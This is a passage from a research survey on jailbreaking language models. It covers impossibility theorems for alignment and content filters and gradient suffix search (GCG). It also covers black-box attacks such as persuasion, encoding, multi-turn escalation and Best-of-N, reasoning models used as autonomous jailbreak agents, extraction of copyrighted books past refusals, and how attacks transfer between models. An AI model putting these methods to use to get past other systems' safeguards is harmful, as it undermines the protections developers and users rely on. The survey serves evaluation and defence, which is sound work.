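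### Behaviour that training makes rare

The experiments describe particular models. Several theorems make more general claims, each under its own assumptions. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model's output as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\, \mathbb{P}_{-} + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{P}_{+}$$

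The number α is the weight of the badly behaved part before anyone enters a prompt. Safety training makes it small. Wolf and colleagues prove that if α is above zero, some prompt will make the whole model behave almost as badly as its bad part. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

Here β measures how strongly each sentence distinguishes the two parts, and ε is how close to the bad part the model must come. If β is 10, ε is 0.1 and α is one in a billion, the formula gives about 2.4 sentences. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer raises this only to 3.1, because the length grows with the logarithm of the rarity.

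The proof assumes that the bad part stays bad after any prompt, and that the two parts remain distinguishable however long the text gets. It isn't clear that real models meet these conditions. A model gives every possible reply some probability, but that alone does not mean it contains a consistently bad part. Wolf and colleagues could not extract the parts from a real model, so they used separately trained models as stand-ins. In a test on Llama 2 13B, the model's behaviour changed after about three sentences, roughly as predicted. But the tests concerned traits such as agreeableness, not dangerous technical help. The theorem also applies only to the model itself, not to a system with outside filters.

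### Judging content by its meaning

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) consider filters that try to block text based on its meaning. They first apply Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program behaves in a forbidden way. They acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory. The theorem also does not rule out a filter that is usually right, or one that blocks whatever it cannot verify.

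Their second result does apply to texts of limited length. They assume that a model can encode its answer using any reversible code the user specifies, and that the filter does not know which codes the user can reverse. Any innocent-looking output might then be a forbidden one in disguise, so a filter that must never let a forbidden meaning through has to block either everything or nothing.

Current models meet the first assumption only partly because they make mistakes with complicated codes, though tools that run programs bring them closer. The standard of safety is also extremely strict, because the proof allows a code that turns one particular forbidden text into one particular harmless sentence. Anyone who could reverse that code would practically have the forbidden text already. Real attackers need codes that work when they don't know the answer in advance, and the theorem does not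 establish how often a filter would miss those.

Glukhov and colleagues also point out that an attacker can assemble a forbidden answer from permitted parts. For example, someone who isn't allowed to see a crossword's solution could ask about each clue in a separate conversation. A filter that checks one exchange at a time can't prevent this without also blocking many harmless questions. This argument rests on weaker assumptions than the theorems do, but it requires the attacker to know how the parts fit together.

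### Filters weaker than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to study filters that run on less computing power than the model they guard. Its main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve. If such puzzles exist, a model can exist that finds and follows harmful instructions hidden in ordinary-looking prompts, while no filter much faster than the model can tell those prompts from innocent ones.

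Cryptographers have good candidates for such puzzles, and companies want filters that cost less to run than their models. The assumption about the model is doubtful, because the theorem shows only that some model has this weakness, and Ball and colleagues concede that the one in their proof may be contrived. The theorem also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internal signals. Some safeguard classifiers use these signals, so the theorem does not cover them.

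A separate theorem covers output filters, including ones with more computing power than the model. It assumes a kind of harm that is too hard for the filter to recognise. This assumption might fit a complex business plan with a hidden discriminatory effect better than it fits plainly dangerous instructions.

The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 results on encoded requests are a simple, real example of the same gap. A filter with GPT-3.5's abilities would have struggled to screen requests that GPT-4 could read.

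### Impossibility and cost

The usual reply is that a proof that an attack exists does not show how hard it is to find. Glukhov and colleagues make a version of this reply themselves, noting that computer security often deals with problems that have no complete solution. They recommend access controls and user monitoring. Perfect virus detection is impossible for much the same reason as perfect filtering, yet virus scanners are still useful. OpenAI's aim of making universal jailbreaks slow to find reflects the same view.

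Wolf and colleagues' formula comes closest to estimating the effort an attack requires. It is somewhat discouraging, since making bad behaviour much rarer only slightly lengthens the prompt needed to elicit it. But the formula doesn't measure how hard that prompt is to find. A three-sentence jailbreak might take an afternoon or several months to find, and an account ban could interrupt the search.

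Ball and colleagues answer that contrived weaknesses are sometimes exploited in practice. They cite a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, in which attackers used a flaw once regarded as theoretical to steal over $60 million. This example is a good reason not to rely on a weak filter alone, but developers can't use it to estimate how likely such an attack is against a particular model, or how much protection a second layer would add.

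## Experiments with access to the model's weights

Researchers can use open models to study directly how hard a jailbreak is to find, which the theorems do not establish. Most of this work builds on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the search method that Zou and colleagues published in July 2023.

### How the search works

GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a string of tokens to it. The program looks for a string that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. It scores each string with a number called the loss:

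$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(y \mid q, s)$$

Here q is the request, s is the added string, and y is an agreeing first sentence that restates the request. A lower loss is better for the attacker. If the agreeing sentence has a probability of one in a million, the loss is about 13.8. A string that raises the probability to one half lowers the loss to about 0.7.

The loss does not depend on the rest of the answer. Zou and colleagues left it out because a harmful request has many possible answers, with no single correct text to aim for, and because a string built to produce one particular text would be useless for other requests. They relied on the model to continue once it had agreed. This fits the later finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply.

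Testing every possible change to the string would take too long, so the program uses gradients to estimate how replacing one token with another would change the loss. It then runs the model on a sample of the most promising replacements, keeps the one that lowers the loss most, and repeats. To build a universal string, it adds up the losses for several requests.

The gradients poorly predict the effect of replacing a whole token. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the predicted ranking of promising replacements with their real effects and found an agreement of only 0.044, on a scale where 1 is perfect. GCG compensates by testing a great many replacements, which is the main reason it needs so much computation.

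### Results in 2023

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. When they built a separate string for each of 100 requests, the attack succeeded on 99% of the requests with Vicuna and 56% with Llama 2. AutoPrompt, the earlier gradient method that GCG extends, succeeded on 95% and 45%.

The universal strings were more of an advance than the strings built for individual requests. The researchers built one string for each model using 25 requests, then tried it on 100 others. It succeeded on 98% of them with Vicuna and 84% with Llama 2, compared with 98% and 35% for AutoPrompt's string. On Llama 2, the shared string also did better than strings built for individual requests, possibly because those fit their own request too closely.

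In a harder test, each attack had to make the model output a specific harmful text word for word. GCG succeeded for 88% of the texts on Vicuna and 57% on Llama 2, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt. These results don't depend on anyone's opinion of what counts as harmful, because outputs were scored only on whether they matched the text.

The strings mostly look like gibberish because nothing in the loss favours grammar or meaning. The search starts from an arbitrary string and can use almost any token, so it keeps stray punctuation and bits of code if they lower the loss. Zou and colleagues note that junk text was of little use in earlier attacks on text classifiers, because the attacker had to preserve the meaning of the text being classified. In a jailbreak the request stays intact, so the added string doesn't have to mean anything. Some strings were still partly readable. In one,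 the search had produced a garbled instruction about how to begin the reply.

### What later versions changed

Some researchers tried to generate readable strings, because a filter that flags improbable text can easily spot gibberish. Others tried to reduce the computation. *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) reports that both kinds of variant had lower success rates than GCG under the conditions of the original test.

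Readable text can still do better on some models. AutoDAN uses a genetic search to produce new prompts from readable ones. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, it scored 64% on Vicuna and 46% on Qwen3-8B under the rubric judge, while GCG scored 34% and 28%. On Llama 2, AutoDAN scored 0% and GCG 18%. AutoDAN also starts from ready-made prompts, so its results depend partly on the work of the people who wrote them. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) warns that this hides part of the effort behind an attack. Under the usual way of counting computation, an attacker who only looked up old jailbreaks in a list would appear to need none.

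Work on making GCG faster has produced clearer gains. The original GCG runs the model about 256,000 times for each request. Li and colleagues cut this to 32,000 runs and reduced the running time to about a seventh. Their version succeeded on 78.1% of requests on average across five open models released between July 2023 and February 2026, and on 88.7% for the newest, Qwen3.5-4B. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, argue that GCG-style searches concentrate too much on requests that are already easy to jailbreak. Their broader search raised the success rates of several GCG-based methods and took less time.

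Some apparent gains depend on how the responses are judged. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) added randomness to the search so that it would get stuck less often. On Llama 3.2 1B, this raised the success rate from 68.7% to 73.6% under keyword matching. When GPT-4o judged the responses, the rate went from 39.9% to 37.8%, a difference within the margin of error.

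Tan and colleagues list a variant of the search aimed at systems that retrieve documents before answering, and others meant to work on models whose weights the attacker can't see. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, six of the nine attacks that use a model's probabilities or gradients need the target's own weights, and the other three use a stand-in model.

### Recent re-tests

In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues ran GCG on both original models and on Qwen3-8B. The table gives their success rates in percent, next to the 2023 rates for strings built for single requests.

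| Model | 2023 result | Keyword matching | Classifier | Rubric judge | Rubric judge, no attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2-7B | 56 | 34 | 4 | 18 | 0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 99 | 90 | 36 | 34 | 24 |
| Qwen3-8B | – | 74 | 24 | 28 | 0 |

The re-test used half as many search steps as the 2023 experiments and a different set of requests, so the judge isn't the only reason for the lower rates. But the three middle columns differ only because of the judge. The last column matters most for Vicuna, which often answered harmful requests without any attack. Under the rubric judge, 17 of the 50 requests succeeded with GCG and 12 succeeded unmodified, so the attack added little.

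Tan and colleagues found a similar gap between judges on other models. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, GCG's success rate was 93.3% under keyword matching and 62.6% when GPT-4o judged the responses. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, GPT-4o judged 4.0% of attacks successful. The rate rose to 12.3% on a separate set of requests for harmful code. They attribute these low rates to the model's size, arguing that the search is harder in larger models. But they kept the searches short to save computation, and the models also differ in their training.

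A comparison by Ehghaghi and colleagues suggests that a model's training affects its resistance to attack at least as much as its size does. With ten attempts per request, GCG scored 99% on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 73% on Qwen2.5-7B, which is consistent with larger models being harder to attack. But it scored only 36% on Qwen3-4B, which is newer and smaller than Qwen2.5-7B.

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis got even lower success rates. On Gemma-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, their version of GCG succeeded barely more often than unmodified requests, which the models refused more than 93% of the time. They suggest that their program may have stopped searching too early, and that developers have probably trained newer models against well-known attacks. The second explanation can't hold for every new model, since Li and colleagues report a success rate of 88.7% on Qwen3.5-4B.

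They also collected published success rates for GCG on Llama-2-7B, all measured with requests from AdvBench. The rates were 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%. They think randomness in the search explains much of this variation, but the rates probably also differ because they come from different tests. For example, the 88% is the rate that Zou and colleagues reported for the 25 requests they had used to build their universal string, whereas their strings for single requests succeeded 56% of the time.

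### What the experiments are good for

Gradient search can reveal weaknesses that prompts in ordinary language would miss. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. The extra training reduced the success rate of PAIR, in which another model keeps revising the prompt, from 98% to 75%, and that of fixed templates from 86% to 83%. But the success rate of GCG, which uses gradient search, rose from 36% to 67%. A developer who had tested only the first two attacks would have concluded that the training helped against jailbreaks in general. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and it doesn't show why GCG became more successful.

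On other models, prompt-based attacks succeed more often than gradient search. On the final version of the open model Tulu 3 8B, templates had a success rate of 90%, PAIR 79% and the gradient-based GCG 54%. Gradient search is therefore more useful as an addition to prompt-based tests than as a replacement for them.

It also gives people who build defences a much harder test than strings built for an undefended model, because they can adapt the loss to the defence. For example, they can search for a string that both produces an agreeing reply and avoids detection. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) uses versions of GCG adapted in this way to re-examine JBShield, a published defence that works on a model's internal representations.

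A failed search is harder to interpret than a successful one, because a better optimiser might have succeeded. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents can improve such optimisers by themselves, and that their best method got past an open safeguard model on 80% of 40 harmful requests, compared with 48% for the best existing method. Low success rates from short searches, such as the 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, are best read as lower limits on what an attacker could achieve.

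The computation required limits who would use these methods. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis needed about 64 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip, to attack 100 requests one at a time, or nearly 40 minutes per request. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that GCG needed about 10 times as much computation as PAIR, and 18 times as much as the templates, to succeed on half of the requests with Qwen2.5-7B. A universal string reduces the computation per request because it can be reused. Even so, someone who has the weights can usually remove refusals more easily by retraining the model or, as Arditi and colleagues did, by erasing its refusal direction. For open models, GCG is therefore more important as a measuring tool than as a likely route to misuse.

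Experiments with access to a model's weights are weak evidence of how vulnerable closed products are. Attack strings built on open models only sometimes transfer to closed ones, and the experiments usually leave out a product's other layers of protection.

In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, the success rate of one optimisation-based attack, LLM-Adaptive, varied widely between models. It succeeded on 91% to 99% of requests with six models, five of them open and the other GPT-3.5 Turbo, but on only 0% to 5% with four closed models (o1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max). It also used more tokens than any of the other 12 attacks, and more than five times as many as the next. The low scores might mean that these four models resisted the attack, or that the search lacked information it could get from open models. Several attacks in ordinary language worked on the four much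 more often, so the low scores don't show that they were secure.

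## Experiments through the chat interface

Most people who try to jailbreak a commercial model have only black-box access. Researchers study attacks under this constraint by writing prompts in ordinary language, which they can run directly on closed products.

### Seven kinds of attack

Published prompt attacks exploit about seven weaknesses, and many attacks combine several. Researchers introduced most of these attacks in 2023 and 2024, and success rates from those years are now mainly of historical interest.

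Role-play attacks give the model a character or a story in which a refusal would seem out of place. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three of the most popular prompts from the Jailbreak Chat website. One succeeded on 99% of 160 forbidden questions with GPT-3.5, on all of them with DeepSeek-V3 and on none with Llama 3. Llama 3 had answered 39% of the same questions when asked plainly, so the prompt made it refuse more often. The researchers suspect that strongly aligned models have rules for rejecting such fixed prompts.

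Persuasion attacks use arguments that work on people, such as appeals to authority. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) found that persuasion raised GPT-4o mini's compliance with objectionable requests from 33.3% to 72.0%. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) covered 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which are their companies' smaller, cheaper models. Persuasion raised compliance with requests about making regulated drugs from 35.3% to 51.3%. The effect was smaller than in the first study, though the models were different.

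Other attacks translate or encode the request into a form that safety training covers less well. In Chu and colleagues' tests, translation into Zulu succeeded on 76% of questions with GPT-4, but on 18% with the small open model Vicuna and 1% with Google's PaLM 2. A standard text encoding worked on 49% of questions with GPT-4 and 14% with GPT-3.5. As in Wei and colleagues' 2023 tests of encoded requests, the more capable model was more vulnerable.

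An attacker can also fill a prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, so that the model continues the pattern. In 2024, Anil and colleagues studied very long series of these dialogues under the name "many-shot jailbreaking". In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, example dialogues worked only slightly better than unmodified requests.

Multi-turn attacks begin with harmless questions and gradually approach the harmful one. Cisco has also tried them on deployed models. Xu and colleagues suggest that these attacks work because safety training consists mostly of short, single exchanges. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) compared Crescendo, a well-known multi-turn attack from 2024, with two methods that rewrite a single prompt. Given the same number of queries, Crescendo did worse than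 both, though it did better on the more resistant models. Panfilov and colleagues attribute its original success to GPT-4, the strong model that wrote its messages.

In plain repetition, the attacker sends many slightly altered copies of a request and needs only one to get through by chance. The best-known version, Best-of-N, dates from 2024.

Finally, an attacker can have another model revise the prompt after each reply, as PAIR does. With up to 50 revisions per question, PAIR succeeded on 76% of Chu and colleagues' questions against Vicuna and 46% against Llama 3. The Llama 3 rate is only seven percentage points above its rate for questions asked without a jailbreak.

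### Thirteen attacks on the same ten models

Success rates from separate papers are hard to compare, so Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models from 2023 to 2025, using requests from HarmBench. The table shows ten of the attacks. The last column is the average number of tokens each attack used per request against Llama 3 8B, including tokens used by any helper model.

| Attack | General approach | Average ASR (%) | Lowest and highest model (%) | Tokens |
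| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReNeLLM | Rewriting, inside an innocent-looking task | 66.60 | 0–91 | 5,682 |
| ActorBreaker | Gradual escalation | 61.35 | 25–79.5 | 81,789 |
| LLM-Adaptive | Optimised text | 57.65 | 0–99 | 444,005 |
| CodeAttacker | Request disguised as a coding task | 54.57 | 28–80 | 889 |
| GPTFuzzer | Variations on ready-made prompts | 52.24 | 1–92.5 | 15,959 |
| PAIR | Revision by another model | 50.19 | 14–80 | 74,162 |
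| PAP | Persuasion | 48.58 | 10–75 | 13,790 |
| MultiJail | Translation | 29.74 | 2–68.5 | 1,827 |
| CipherChat | Encoding | 27.42 | 0.5–68 | 3,890 |
| Best-of-N | Repetition | 18.13 | 3.5–42.5 | 28,781 |

The averages hide large differences between models. ReNeLLM succeeded on 79.5% of requests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on none with Qwen2.5-Max. To measure how unevenly an attack's success is spread, Xu and colleagues add up the squares of each model's share of the total:

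$$\mathrm{CIPA} = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_N^2, \qquad s_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_N}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the attack success rate on model i, and $s_i$ is that model's share. The index is 0.10 if all ten models are equally vulnerable and 1 if only one is vulnerable. ActorBreaker scored 0.11, close to the minimum. LLM-Adaptive scored 0.16, about the score of an attack that works equally well on six models and never on the other four.

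The success rate averaged over all 13 attacks was 16.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini, 23.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 23.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 61.9% for Mistral 7B, from 2023. Xu and colleagues conclude that recent models are much more robust, and two further experiments suggested that exposure to HarmBench in training does not fully explain the difference. But Qwen3-235B, one of the newest models in the comparison, averaged 61.8%, so the developer's choices seem to matter at least as much as the release date.

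An average over attacks also understates a model's vulnerability, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works best. For each of the ten models, at least one attack succeeded on at least 64% of requests. Even against o1-mini, the most resistant model on average, ReNeLLM succeeded on 68.5%.

CodeAttacker used the fewest tokens, 889 per request, and took about 15 seconds. LLM-Adaptive used 444,005 tokens, about 500 times as many, and took 11 minutes. At one dollar per million tokens, an LLM-Adaptive request would cost 44 cents. The difference matters to a researcher who tests thousands of requests on many models, but it would hardly deter someone who wants one answer.

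Xu and colleagues also repeated each attack ten times on 12 questions and measured how much the outcome varied. LLM-Adaptive varied least and ReNeLLM most. This measure doesn't distinguish an attack that always fails from one that always succeeds. ReNeLLM's inconsistency is only a small drawback for an attacker who can try again.

### Reasoning models as attackers

PAIR and similar methods use a program that scores replies and asks the attacking model for revisions. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026, *Nature Communications*) tested whether a reasoning model could jailbreak other models without such a program. The researchers gave four reasoning models written instructions and a harmful goal, and left each to hold a ten-turn conversation with each of nine target models. There were 70 goals in seven categories, including cybercrime,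 weapons and poison. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 scored every reply from 0 to 5, and the last two were also among the targets. A jailbreak counted only if it reached 5, the score for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow.

The headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 goals reached the top score at least once. Each goal had 360 chances, across four attackers, nine targets and ten turns. Single replies reached the top score much less often, from 2.31% of replies on drugs to 7.89% on cybercrime.

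The rates for individual targets are more informative, though they still combine the efforts of all four attackers.

| Target | Goals that reached the top score (%) |
| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43 |
| Qwen3 30B | 71.43 |
| GPT-4o | 61.43 |
| o4-mini | 34.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.86 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.86 |

Claude 4 Sonnet resisted 68 of the 70 goals, and Llama 3.1 70B and o4-mini also resisted most of them. Claude 4 Sonnet refused in half of its replies, compared with about 4% for DeepSeek-V3.

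The attackers differed as much as the targets. DeepSeek-R1 reached the top score with at least one target on 90% of goals, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on only 13%. Qwen3's messages often revealed its strategy, and it sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 usually stopped once it had succeeded, while Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail.

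Hagendorff and colleagues ran two controls. When they put the 70 requests to the targets directly, the replies were mostly harmless, and even DeepSeek-V3 reached the top score on only about 4% of them. They also replaced the reasoning attackers with DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before it answers, and only 4 of 900 replies reached the top score. They conclude that reasoning is essential to the attack. The second control is only moderate evidence for this, because it tested one non-reasoning attacker on ten of the 70 requests. Qwen3's poor results show that reasoning is not enough by itself.

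The attackers were also not fully autonomous. They mostly followed written instructions that suggested persuasive strategies and explained how to handle refusals. A brief order to jailbreak the target did not appear to work, so someone still had to write good instructions, although the same ones were used for every goal and target. The researchers could not confirm that all the harmful answers were accurate.

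### The capability gap

Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which each generation of models becomes better at breaking other models' safeguards. But new models are also targets, and better reasoning may help them recognise an attack. Panfilov and colleagues measured both effects across more than 600 attacker-target pairs.

They first retrained 22 open models to remove their refusals, so that none would decline to act as an attacker. These models then ran up to four attacks (PAIR, a related method called TAP, persuasion and Crescendo) against 29 targets. Each attack had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests, and the researchers kept the best attack for each pair of attacker and target. They measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

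Attackers with higher exam scores succeeded more often, in a nearly straight line. Scores in subjects such as psychology predicted success better than scores in science and engineering, which may mean that attacking draws on an understanding of people. Targets with higher scores were harder to break. What mattered most was the difference between the two, which Panfilov and colleagues define as

$$\delta = \log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

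where a is the attacker's exam score and t is the target's, both as fractions. The gap is zero when the scores are equal and negative when the target is more capable. They then fitted a curve to each target:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(k\delta + c)}}$$

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat near 0% and 100% and steep in between. The constant k sets how steep it is, and c sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable. The median values were 1.73 for k and −0.79 for c. For an attacker that scores 62%, about the same as the best attacker in the study, the predicted success rate is 68% against a target that scores 40%, 31% against a target with the same score, and 9% against a target that scores 80%.

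If the curve holds, a model becomes less safe after its release even if it doesn't change, because stronger attackers keep appearing. Panfilov and colleagues advise companies to retest deployed models whenever someone releases a much stronger open model. The curve also predicts that human testers will find fewer jailbreaks as models become more capable than they are. This forecast is less secure because it represents a person by an assumed exam score of 89.8%, and because people can learn from one success and reuse the trick on the next request, whereas the four attacks do not.

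Capability only partly explains attack success. Four early Llama models resisted far stronger attackers, probably because of heavy safety training, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the forecast. Similarly, in Hagendorff and colleagues' results, Llama 3.1 70B is less capable than Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet attackers jailbroke it on fewer than half as many goals.

Special training might also turn a weak model into a strong attacker. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated) describes models with a billion parameters that learned to jailbreak much larger ones through reinforcement learning. An exam score would badly underestimate such a model's ability to attack. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge this but note that attackers trained against one target often do poorly against newer ones.

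### Power laws and persistence

An attacker who is weaker than the target can still try more often. According to Panfilov and colleagues, Hughes and colleagues found that the success of Best-of-N follows a power law in the number of attempts, and Anil and colleagues found a power law in the number of harmful examples placed in a prompt. For repeated attempts, researchers usually write such a law as

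$$-\log \mathrm{ASR}(K) \approx a K^{-b}$$

where K is the number of attempts, and a and b are positive constants fitted to the results. When the success rate is high, the left side is roughly the share of requests that still resist. Suppose a is 2 and b is 0.5. The success rate is then about 14% with one attempt, 82% with 100 and 98% with 10,000.

This is slower than the formula for independent attempts would suggest. When every request has the same chance p, the share that still resists, $(1-p)^K$, shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues explained in 2025 how exponential curves for single requests can combine into a power law. A simple case shows the idea. Let the chance of success vary evenly from 0 to 1 across requests. The average share that still resists is

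$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^K\,dp = \frac{1}{K+1}$$

After nine attempts, 10% of requests remain unbroken, and after 99 attempts, 1% do. Progress slows because the easy requests break early, leaving the harder ones for later attempts. If every request instead had a 50% chance of breaking on each attempt, only 0.2% would remain after nine.

Under the law, more attempts keep helping a determined attacker, but each further gain takes more attempts than the last. An attacker who would accept an answer to any of several requests will probably succeed early, while one who needs a particular answer may have picked a hard request and need thousands of attempts.

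Defenders can use the law to estimate from a few hundred attempts what several thousand would achieve. The law also suggests that making a model somewhat more resistant may not delay an attacker for long. If b is 0.5, a defence that doubles a forces the attacker to make four times as many attempts, which is little extra trouble if the attack is automated. A ban after the first fifty attempts would be more effective, provided the attacker can't easily open another account.

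The law describes past results, so it may not hold outside them. If some requests can never succeed, the success rate will level off below 100%. The model's maximum prompt length also limits how many examples an attacker can include, but not how many times an attacker can try. Best-of-N's low average in Xu and colleagues' comparison is therefore best read as its result for one modest number of attempts.

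### Memorised books

Companies also use training and filters to stop models from reproducing long passages of copyrighted books. These passages suit experiments well because a researcher can compare the output with the printed text and does not need a judge to decide whether the output is harmful.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover 13 books, 11 of them in copyright, from four commercial models. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more until it refused, it finished, or they reached the query limit. If a model refused at the start, they used Best-of-N with up to 10,000 attempts. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order. The table gives the results for the first Harry Potter book.

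| Model | Attempts to get past the first refusal | Share of the book recovered (%) | Cost of the continuation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none needed | 76.8 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none needed | 70.3 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0 | $1.37 |

The results can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each and usually report the best run. They also chose mostly books that an open model had memorised, according to an earlier study. Even so, most experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced four books almost completely, including *1984*. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published after all four models had finished training and recovered none of it.

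GPT-4.1 needed about 20 times as many attempts as Claude and then refused to continue after the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues recovered more text when they started afresh at each chapter and repeated refused requests after a delay, since the same request could fail once and succeed later. The researchers informed the four companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. At the end of that period, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

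In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) recovered books by fine-tuning models, or training them further on chosen examples. Fine-tuning requires more access than a chat window provides, though OpenAI and Google sell that access for some models. The researchers trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. The models then reproduced up to 85–90% of books that were not among the training examples. Models trained only on Haruki Murakami's novels also reproduced text from books by more than 30 other authors.

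These percentages are not comparable with those for Harry Potter because Liu and colleagues count any match of five or more words in any of 100 samples per passage. In the tests across authors, about three quarters of the matched words were in runs of fewer than ten words. For some books, the figures are still high when only long runs are counted. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words, whereas its longest run from any of the 81 test books had been 26 words before fine-tuning.

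They also compared two versions of the open model Llama 3.1 405B. The version without instruction training reproduced the books readily, while the instruction-trained version hardly did. After fine-tuning on Murakami, the instruction-trained version reproduced most of the text, so instruction training had made recitation unlikely without erasing what the model had memorised.

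## Experiments on transfer between models

An attack transfers when it is developed on one model, the source, and also succeeds on another, the target. An attacker who needed thousands of attempts to break the source may be able to use the result on the target immediately. Transfer matters most for closed models, because an attacker can search on an open model for as long as they like, without risking an account ban, and send only the finished prompt to the closed one.

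### How to measure transfer

Researchers build attacks on several source models and try each attack on every target model. In this invented example, the numbers are the percentages of requests that succeed. Ash 2 is the successor to Ash 1, and other companies make Birch and Cedar.

| Source | Ash 1 | Ash 2 | Birch | Cedar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ash 1 | 90 | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Ash 2 | 70 | 85 | 6 | 2 |
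| Birch | 12 | 8 | 80 | 4 |
| Cedar | 30 | 26 | 40 | 60 |

The diagonal, from 90% down to 60%, gives each attack's success on the model it was built on, so it doesn't measure transfer. The other twelve numbers average 24%, but six of them are 10% or lower and two are 70% or higher. Transfer between two models also depends on which one is the source. Prompts built on Cedar, the hardest model to break, work on 40% of requests with Birch, while prompts built on Birch work on only 4% with Cedar.

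Two attacks can have similar average transfer rates but work on different models. *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024) built attacks on Llama-2-7B and tested them on six other models. Strings from gradient search (GCG) succeeded 7.2% of the time on average, and AutoDAN's readable prompts 7.5%. But GCG succeeded mostly on GPT-3.5, where its rate was 30% and AutoDAN's was 7%. AutoDAN succeeded mostly on Vicuna-7B, where its rate was 35% and GCG's was 8%. Neither attack exceeded 3% on any of the other four models.

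Definitions of the transfer rate also differ. Xu and colleagues count every prompt built on the source, including those that failed there. They then divide the success rate on the target, η, by the success rate on the source, α, to get a transfer ratio:

$$\gamma = \frac{\eta}{\alpha}$$

Other researchers count only the prompts that worked on the source. Suppose 60 of 100 prompts work on the source and 30 work on the target, including 27 of those 60. By Xu and colleagues' definition, the transfer rate is 30% (30 of 100) and the ratio is 0.5 (30/60). If only prompts that worked on the source are counted, the transfer rate is 45% (27 of 60).

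Transfer between model families needs separate tests from transfer between versions of one model. An attack can also transfer between requests on the same model, and a jailbreak that does this is called universal. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for properties that predict when optimised suffixes will transfer. Similarity of meaning between requests predicted transfer only weakly. The stronger predictors were how much the request alone activated the model's refusal direction and how far the suffix pushed the model's activations away from that direction.

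### The 2023 strings on closed models

A 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues made transfer a prominent concern. They used GCG to build strings on two sizes of Vicuna, and one more on Vicuna together with Guanaco, another open model. Each search used 25 requests. They then tested the strings on the commercial models of the time, using 388 test requests. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
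| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of two Vicuna strings | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
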